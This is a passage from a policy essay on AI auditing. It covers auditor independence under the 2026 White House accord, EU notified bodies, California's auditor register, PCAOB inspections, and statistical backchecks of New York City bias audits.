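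Using another company's model to read the transcripts would have been a real improvement, but it would have raised only the middle grade, to 2, and left the overall grade at 1. Readers should therefore ask for all three grades. The scale also gives no credit for working unpaid, and because it doesn't measure scope, it takes nothing off for OpenAI's limit of one week of logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the scale to estimate how many missed faults an audit would report. They openly assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the auditee 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator 100%. The 90% figure looks optimistic compared with the rate in Gujarat, where auditors paid by the plants reported at most about 12% of particulate violations. The comparison is rough, since many of those auditors probably never took a reading and so had nothing to conceal.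 But payment can also affect how hard an auditor looks, which the model's reporting rates don't cover.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

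Each company committed to four layers of checks (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The company sets up internal controls on its models, such as monitoring for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether they work. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

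In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't say who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is correct, because a developer could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with the consultants who designed its controls.

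On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an auditor that the developer hires and pays scores at most 2 for control. The reported terms include none of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. The developer picks the auditor, nobody has fixed the fee, and there is no provision for anyone to repeat part of the work.

The timetable could create another conflict of interest. The auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. The companies promised to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A developer in a hurry may ask its new auditor to help write those standards, in which case the auditor would be judging its own advice.

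The board committee could correct some of this without waiting for Congress by choosing the auditor itself, setting the fee for several years in advance, barring the auditor from consulting work, and forbidding managers to dismiss it. Independent directors have less reason than managers to hide a problem, but they still answer to shareholders, who may prefer a clean report before a share sale or a product launch.

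The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to create a common fund to pay auditors and let an outside body assign them. A developer that wanted to dismiss its auditor over a bad report would then have to persuade someone outside its own management.

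## Who is qualified to audit

An auditor that no developer can fire may still not know how to test a hiring tool. The supermarket chain can ask who pays the auditor, but it would need much of the auditor's skill to judge that skill. It therefore relies on outside confirmation that the auditor is competent, such as accreditation or a listing in a government register.

### The European chain of trust

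Private companies in the EU have long checked products such as pacemakers and lifts before sale, and the AI Act uses the same system. To do this work, a company normally shows that it meets a standard written for auditors. ISO/IEC 17065 covers companies that certify products, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers those that certify management systems, the rules and routines an organisation works by. Neither the EU nor its member states have set a standard for outside assessments under the AI Act's own procedure, but Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065. This seems the right choice, because an auditor accredited only for management systems has not shown that it can assess a technical system.

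Each member state has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. Its assessors interview the auditing company's staff, read some of its files and watch some of its auditors at work. If they are satisfied, they accredit the company for particular kinds of audit. A notifying authority, also a public body, then decides whether to designate the company as a notified body. It can accept evidence of competence other than accreditation, but the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks.

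National accreditation bodies also send teams to review how their counterparts in other countries work, which is why an accreditation granted in Portugal counts in Poland.

| Who checks | Whom they check | What they look at | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | The provider of the AI system | Management system, technical documentation and test data | A fault that the documents and data leave out |
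| National accreditation body | The notified body | Staff, procedures, some finished files and a few audits in progress | A false clean report outside the sample |
| Notifying authority | The notified body | Accreditation or other evidence, independence and insurance | Most of what the accreditor missed |
| Accreditors from other countries | The national accreditation body | Its procedures and a few of its assessments | Nearly anything about a particular AI system |

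Only the notified body examines the AI system. Suppose it issues 300 certificates a year, six of them wrongly, and the accreditor reads 15 files chosen at random. The accreditor has about a 27% chance of picking at least one of the six, and would catch the error only if the file showed it. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that an auditor has trained staff and sensible procedures, but weak evidence that any one of its reports is correct.

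### When the AI Act requires a notified body

The provider of a hiring tool assesses it under Annex VI, without a notified body. The provider of a biometric system can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If the standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body under Annex VII, according to the European Commission's text of Article 43. It can choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, in which case a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

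Under Annex VII, the notified body has access to the training, validation and testing data as well as the provider's management system and documents. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model when other ways of checking have failed. After issuing a certificate, it periodically audits the management system and may test the AI again.

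Many of the assessment procedures for AI inside products such as medical devices predate the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some of them would let an assessor examine the AI without examining how the company managed it. They also warned that the Commission's proposed remedy could cause the reverse problem, with assessors examining the company but not testing the AI. The final amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), avoid both problems by requiring an assessment of the management system and keeping the assessor's powers to see data and run tests. The amendments don't appear to close another gap that Jacobs and colleagues found. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, so AI used as a safety component in them doesn't count as high-risk.

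The amendments also change who picks the auditor in a few cases. Where the AI Office supervises a system that needs outside assessment, the Commission gives the job to a notified body and can take it away if the work is poor. The provider pays that body directly. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat experiment than most AI audits are, although nobody pools the fees or repeats part of the work.

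### A chain with missing links

An EU member state can't designate anyone to audit until it has a notifying authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities, but only nine of the 27 had designated both by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, writes that designation under the AI Act can begin only after the EU and national governments have adopted implementing rules, which might happen in early 2027. On that timetable, there would still be no notified bodies designated under the Act in December 2026.

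As a stopgap, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act let bodies already notified under product laws assess the AI in those products, provided the bodies have been checked against the Act's main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect.

The EU has designated 53 bodies to assess medical devices and diagnostic tests, all of which the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed. But a body that knows how to assess an infusion pump may have nobody who can tell whether a neural network's test data overlapped with its training data.

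### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor that doesn't need a notified body can still pay for a certificate. The best-known one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. To get it, the vendor must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It must also consider a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. Finally, it must audit itself and have its top managers review the results.

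The standard sets no limit on how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women. A vendor could set its own limit at a gap of ten percentage points, record its reasons, stay within that limit and qualify for a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 by specifying what their auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate an audit's length. Certificates last three years, with a visit at least once a year. The general rules forbid companies from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

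The data scientist who left one region out of the bias test recorded rates of 20% and 19%. A certifier might ask for a sample of test records and find this one. It would count the record in the vendor's favour, because the vendor had run a bias test, written down the result and had the right person sign it. To discover the missing region, the certifier would have to compare the record with the original data, and an audit of a management system may not include that step.

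The chain should also check who issued the certificate. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify organizations, and a certifier can sell certificates without being accredited. An accreditor's public list will show whether the certifier is accredited and whether that accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

### The PIP breast implants

The European system failed badly with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

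PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. EU law required it to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants and make periodic visits. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that staff hid the evidence before the visits. The design file that TÜV Rheinland examined described the approved gel, not the product PIP was making.

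During those years TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Even an auditor who knew no chemistry could have used the purchase records as a control total, comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the amount its implants required. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each contains 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved gel, the other 20 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

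Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In February 2017, the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records (case C-219/15). But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages from them.

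The duty to act on evidence gives little protection against fraud. The invoices would have raised suspicion, but a notified body that suspected nothing had no general duty to read them. A company that hid its fraud well enough could therefore limit what its auditor was required to check.

National courts then reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

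Better accreditation would probably not have exposed PIP, because TÜV Rheinland was an experienced certifier using a recognised procedure that was itself flawed. The EU later changed that procedure through the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Annex VII of the AI Act allows extra tests at periodic audits but doesn't require unannounced visits. Without them, a biometrics provider could always know when the auditor is coming and have time to tidy its records.

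### California's register of auditors

California adopted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 (chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes) sets up a register, and SB 813 (chapter 179) provides for a more select group of designated auditors.

The final text of the first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The supermarket chain can probably still use an unregistered auditor if the audit only checks the hiring tool against the vendor's own promise.

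To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Audit teams must by law be competent, but the law sets no examination and doesn't require the agency to test anyone's skill before registration. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. However, registered auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement, and buyers may well mistake the number for an endorsement.

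The law is stronger on what auditors must document. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and they must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Such a rule would require disclosures like FTI's note that X had withheld material. But the report goes to the auditee, in this case the vendor, so the chain has to ask the vendor for a copy.

Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of completing an audit. The final law dropped that ban. An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit, but may apply the day after it ends. The law still restricts movement in the opposite direction: an audit firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for what is being audited. This keeps people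 from judging their own recent work, but it does not address auditors who are lenient in the hope of a job offer.

A separate rule covers licensed accountants, who are deemed to meet the law's requirements on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards require competence for each engagement, but an accountancy licence is evidence of accounting skill, and its holder may never have tested a machine-learning system. Complaints against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which would have to judge whether they had audited an AI system properly.

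The cost of the register may also affect who joins it. In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that, 50 registered auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could subsidise small firms.

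### Designated verification organisations

SB 813 is stricter. It requires the same agency to write, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and enough documentation for the agency to verify their claims. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

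No company has to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

Late changes weakened the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits. The final law has no commission and requires neither standard. The agency will decide who may call itself an IVO, but two IVOs could still judge the same model by different criteria.

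An earlier definition also required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final criteria mention only operational and management dependence. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result, but it must keep financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An auditor that earned 60% of its income from one developer might still qualify, depending on how the agency writes the detailed rules.

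Other bills also address who should assess AI, including Virginia's HB 797 and a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. If several governments approve auditors under different rules, a developer could look for an auditor approved under the least strict rules. The EU uses peer review among accreditors to limit this problem, but the American states have no equivalent for AI.

### Registration before mandates, or after?

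California is registering auditors before it requires most companies to hire one. Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from a philanthropic investment organisation, supports the two bills together as a durable framework for AI safety. The argument for this order is that a mandate without qualified auditors produces bad audits. Companies facing a deadline will hire whoever is available, and the cheapest auditor may be one who skips the tests, as happened in Gujarat. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules also supports this argument.

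Critics of registering auditors before requiring audits can argue that few firms will train auditors without a mandate, and that the state will have seen few real audits when it writes its criteria. A register could also do harm if companies advertise an official-looking registration number while legislators put off the harder decision of whether to require audits.

The history of accounting fits the case for registration better. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, so the country already had a profession to do the work when Congress first required audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933. But accountants could practise before the law required anyone to hire them because banks and investors were already paying for audits. AI auditors also have some private customers, though probably too few to support a profession that can assess the most advanced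 models.

A legislature could also phase in the two together. It could open the register at once, set a date for mandatory audits several years ahead, and begin with the few kinds of audit that people already know how to do, such as bias tests of hiring tools. Auditors would then have a reason to train, and the state would have time to remove bad ones. But the date has to be credible, and firms may be slower to invest after the EU's postponement. Illinois's SB 315 would create some of the demand for audits that California's laws do not.

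### How many competent auditors exist

Nobody has a reliable count of competent AI auditors, and the best evidence of a shortage comes from people in the industry. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports Team-NB's warning that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB's members would gain from quick designation, but the lack of national authorities supports the warning. However, the warning is about a shortage of designated bodies, which governments could ease through administrative action, whereas a shortage of people who can test a neural network would take years of training to fix.

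Who is qualified also depends on the audit. Many statisticians could compare a hiring tool's recommendation rates for men and women, but far fewer people could judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

California's register will make it easier to count auditors, but it won't help people judge which ones are good. Testing laboratories already face a more direct check. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for accrediting them, laboratories should compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Often an organiser sends every laboratory identical samples after establishing what they contain.

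A regulator could do the same with AI auditors by giving each applicant ten hiring tools, five of them with a planted bias, without revealing how many were faulty. An auditor who catches only half of such faults would find all five about 3% of the time, and one who fails every tool would be wrong about the five sound ones. California's agency could make this test part of the application to become an IVO, since it writes the requirements under SB 813. Passing would show that an auditor can find these faults in a test, but not that the auditor would look as hard when a client is paying.

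## Re-examining finished audits

Finding planted biases in a test shows an auditor's skill, but someone has to re-examine reports the auditor has already signed to learn how well the auditor works for paying clients.

### Reading, inspecting and repeating

A regulator checking a clean report on the hiring tool could read the auditor's file. The file may reveal faulty reasoning or skipped tests, but not that a region is missing from the vendor's data.

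The regulator could instead inspect the audit firm. An inspector would ask how the firm trains and supervises its staff, who reviews a report before it goes out, and whether partners earn more for good audits or for keeping clients. The answers are relevant to all the firm's audits and may explain why some are poor, but the regulator couldn't tell from them how many of the firm's reports were wrong.

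The regulator could also pay a second auditor to repeat all or part of the audit, which is called a backcheck. The second auditor might take the applications from the supermarket chain's website instead of the vendor's file, run the tool and recalculate the rates. Only backchecks can measure how often clean reports are false, because they alone produce a second result to compare with the original. In Gujarat, engineers using their own instruments showed that auditors had missed most of the violations.

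To estimate an error rate, the regulator has to repeat audits chosen at random. If it repeats only those that drew complaints, it will probably find plenty of errors but learn little about the rest. It also needs the version of the tool that the auditor tested. If the vendor has since retrained the tool, a different result could mean that the auditor was wrong or only that the tool has changed. The regulator could therefore require vendors to keep a fingerprinted copy of each audited version.

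Two honest auditors can also disagree by chance. Suppose each tests the tool on a separate random sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool recommends about 20% of both. The typical chance error in each auditor's measured gap is 1.8 percentage points, so the typical chance difference between their two gaps is:

**√(0.018² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.025**

That is 2.5 points. The two gaps will differ by more than five points about one time in 20, so the regulator might tolerate a difference of up to five. If both auditors use the same applications and the tool always gives an application the same score, the regulator should tolerate no difference.

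### Estimating how many clean reports are false

Suppose the regulator picks 100 clean reports at random, repeats the audits and finds that 12 of the reports were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 12%, but a different 100 would probably have given a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a range, and a common formula for its two ends is:

**( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )**

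Here *p* is the share of errors found (0.12), *n* is the number of audits repeated (100), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The true rate lies between about 7% and 20%. A rate much below 7% would rarely produce 12 or more errors in 100 audits, and a rate much above 20% would rarely produce 12 or fewer.

The range is wide, but it would be enough to refute a claim by the auditing profession that only one clean report in 50 was false. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many backchecks. If the regulator repeated 400 audits and found 48 errors, the range would narrow to between 9% and 16%.

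Backcheckers also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, the 12 they found would mean there are about 15 in the 100 reports, and the range becomes roughly 9% to 25%. The regulator could estimate the share they catch by planting faults in some of the tools it sends them.

### The penalty that deters a false report

Backchecks can also discourage auditors from filing false reports. Suppose a false clean report earns the auditor $200,000 in future business from a grateful vendor. The regulator backchecks 20% of audits, and a backcheck catches 80% of errors, so the chance of being caught is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

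**0.2 × 0.8 × penalty > $200,000**

**penalty > $1,250,000**

If the regulator backchecked only 5% of audits, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million. A fine that large may not deter a small audit firm, which can lose no more than it owns. For such a firm, the regulator would have to backcheck more often or threaten something other than a fine, such as revoking its right to audit.

A large penalty also hurts honest auditors. If an auditor gets 5% of reports wrong by mistake, and the regulator fines every error that a backcheck finds $1.25 million, the expected cost is $10,000 per audit. Auditors would charge more or turn away the vendors whose tools are hardest to assess. The regulator would do better to read the auditor's file after a failed backcheck and reserve the full penalty for auditors who skipped or invented tests.

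### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines accountants' audit work. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB board member.

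The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how an inspection works. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the audit firm can't influence their choice. They generally concentrate on the parts of an audit where a serious error is most likely, read the working papers and interview the team. If they see a problem, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm may reply before the board decides what to include in its report.

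The most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, mean that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed it. The published report identifies the client only by a letter and usually an industry, so shareholders can't tell whether the deficient audit was of their company. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

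The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
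| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four firms fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Other auditors do worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025.

These percentages don't show what share of a firm's audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly pick audits they think are risky. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Only the 12 random audits could support a general estimate, and 12 clean results rule out only a deficiency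 rate above about 22%. Adding the 12 random audits from 2024, which were also clean, lowers that limit to about 12%.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported on an earlier project in which the PCAOB explored greater use of random selection to get a broader picture of audit quality.

### Why a deficiency is not a wrong conclusion

Deloitte's most serious case in 2025 was an audit of a consumer goods company. The auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used to record revenue in some business units, and one of their samples was too small. The company's revenue figure may still have been right. The inspectors found no incorrect opinion in any of the 64 audits.

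PCAOB inspectors would often be unable to tell whether a client's accounts were wrong, because they see the papers the auditor kept and whatever the client has published, but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. An inspector reading a file like EY's on Wirecard could not have established that the cash didn't exist, but could have seen that nobody had asked the bank about it, which would still have been a useful finding.

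Accountants' representatives stress that deficiencies seldom lead to corrected accounts. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality counts one such case among 312 audits reviewed in 2025, which matches the total for the six largest firms. NACD, an association of company directors, published an earlier analysis by the same industry body, covering 4,668 inspections from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors judged 1,451 of those audits deficient (31%), and 37 led to a major restatement of the accounts (0.8%). NACD concludes that inspections confirm the auditors' opinions 99% of the time.

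Inspectors read the audit files but never checked the accounts against the companies' own records, so an inspection that prompted no restatement did not confirm the accounts. The 0.8% is the share of audits in which reading the file led to a major correction, so it is closer to a minimum for the error rate among the inspected audits than to an estimate of it. If backcheckers had repeated the same 4,668 audits from the companies' books, they might have found 40 wrong opinions or 400.

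### A regulator under pressure

The sudden improvement in 2025 has also raised doubts about the inspections themselves. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, a critic calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%.

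The audit firms may have improved that much. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members since President Trump returned to office, and has cut its budget and staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision. Firms can contest findings before publication, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, so the critic suspects, while admitting that this is speculation, that the board may have dropped some findings after complaints. Outsiders can't check this, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential.

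Random backchecks would help here. If independent teams had repeated the same number of audits each year by the same method, a fall from 20% to 8% would be much harder to attribute to leniency.

The PCAOB is instead moving towards inspecting firms. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, called the current selection of audits a "non-statistical sample" that gives an incomplete view of how a firm works. He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control and use individual files mainly to see how those controls work in practice. The board member who gave the earlier speech supports more attention to quality control but would hesitate to abandon the current reviews before finding out whether they have improved audits more than anything else has. That caution seems wise. Better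 quality control may prevent errors, but inspecting it gives the public even less information about how many errors remain.

Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board approved both in November 2026. The strategy covers 2026 to 2030 and includes an overhaul of inspections. The SEC still has to approve the budget. According to CFO Dive, the SEC set the 2026 budget at $362 million, 9.4% below the year before.

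### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI, one that moves as fast as the private sector. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval, and it could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, so that an auditor could qualify in, say, information security without claiming to understand biological risks.

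The proposed public analysis of audit quality, funded by AI companies and others, could begin without a new law. But an analyst who depends on AI companies for money has some of the same reasons to soften criticism as an auditor who does. Listed companies and brokers must pay a fee that funds the PCAOB, so no single company can punish it by withdrawing funding. AI developers could pay a similar levy.

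One objection to copying the PCAOB is that there would be too few audits to measure an error rate well. If six developers each had one audit a year and the new body repeated all six without finding an error, it could only rule out error rates above about 39%. It could learn more by repeating individual claims, such as whether a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, since one audit may contain dozens. But claims checked by the same team tend to be right or wrong together, so it would learn less from 100 claims in six audits than from 100 separate audits.

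The PCAOB also judges files against detailed written standards, which frontier AI auditing mostly lacks. If the standards are as vague as the DNA software standard that Jin and colleagues studied, inspectors will end up confirming that auditors "considered" the right things. This is a good reason to begin with measurable claims, but not to wait for complete standards. Repeated audits would show where auditors reach different answers and need a rule.

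Developers may object that another organisation would see their secrets. To address this, inspectors could work on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditors they are checking. The inspection body would also have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as developers and auditors, and keep former auditors from inspecting their old employers' work.

The PCAOB's recent history points to a more serious problem. Government approval would give the new body authority, but a government that approves its standards, appoints its board and sets its budget can also weaken it without abolishing it. A levy fixed in law for several years, and a legal duty to publish the results of a minimum number of random backchecks, would make it harder to weaken the body unnoticed. Without such a duty, a body closely modelled on the PCAOB would mostly review auditors' files, which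 would be unlikely to reveal that a developer had deceived its auditor.

### New York City's bias audits

The bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires would be much easier to repeat than an audit of a frontier developer. The auditor uses data on past applicants to calculate how often the tool selected people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these figures. The audits do not cover age or disability, and the city's rules let the auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

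The rules require the auditor to be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct financial interest in either. The auditor needs no licence or accreditation, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, so the supermarket chain could publish a clean audit based entirely on people who applied to banks.

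Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites, including its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios. They don't have to publish the underlying data, so readers can check the impact ratios against the rates but can't tell whether any applicants are missing.

Employers must also decide whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. A chain that says its managers give the score and the interview equal weight may conclude that it needs no audit.

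*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 of them (less than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider can't tell which of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided theirs fell outside the definition, and others may have ignored the law. Compliance could therefore have been anywhere from below 5% to nearly complete.

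Nearly all the audits the investigators found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 can stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and publish nothing.

### What the Comptroller's auditors tested

DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6.

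DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found one possible reason when they called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

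DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. The Comptroller's auditors attributed the difference partly to the fact that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

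The 17 violations are only potential, and one company can account for several, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. The 32 companies are also not typical, because they had all published an audit, while most of the employers in *Null Compliance* had not.

In this backcheck of DCWP's review, the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found far more problems, but they did not test whether the bias audits were accurate. To do that, they would have had to obtain the applicants' records and recalculate the rates. Suppose one of the 32 companies had published an impact ratio of 0.86, based on a file that omitted 50 rejected women, when the true ratio was 0.75. The Comptroller's auditors could still have passed it if an independent auditor had done the work, the arithmetic was right and the summary was on the website. Nobody knows how many of the published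 ratios are wrong in this way.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better records of complaints, and help from the technology office. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews, system documents and tool demonstrations in its investigations.

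The agency declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it might look at some. These refusals weaken its claim that non-compliance is rare, because an agency that relies on a small number of complaints would see little evidence of violations even if they were common.

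Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and the agency has gained money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. DCWP promised to follow the recommendations, but in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still treated their adoption as an open question.

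The promised demonstrations and document reviews would bring DCWP closer to repeating the audits. The department could choose 20 published audits at random, ask for the applicant data for each, compare the number of applicants with the employer's own hiring records, and recalculate the ratios. If all 20 passed these checks, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the published audits were wrong.

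## What an audit proves to a regulator

Whether an error rate of 14% is tolerable depends on what the law lets a company do with a clean report. A New York employer that has published a bias audit has met the legal requirement to have one, but rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination. Under a bill California considered in 2025, a clean report would have left most people injured by an AI system with no legal claim.

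### Four legal effects

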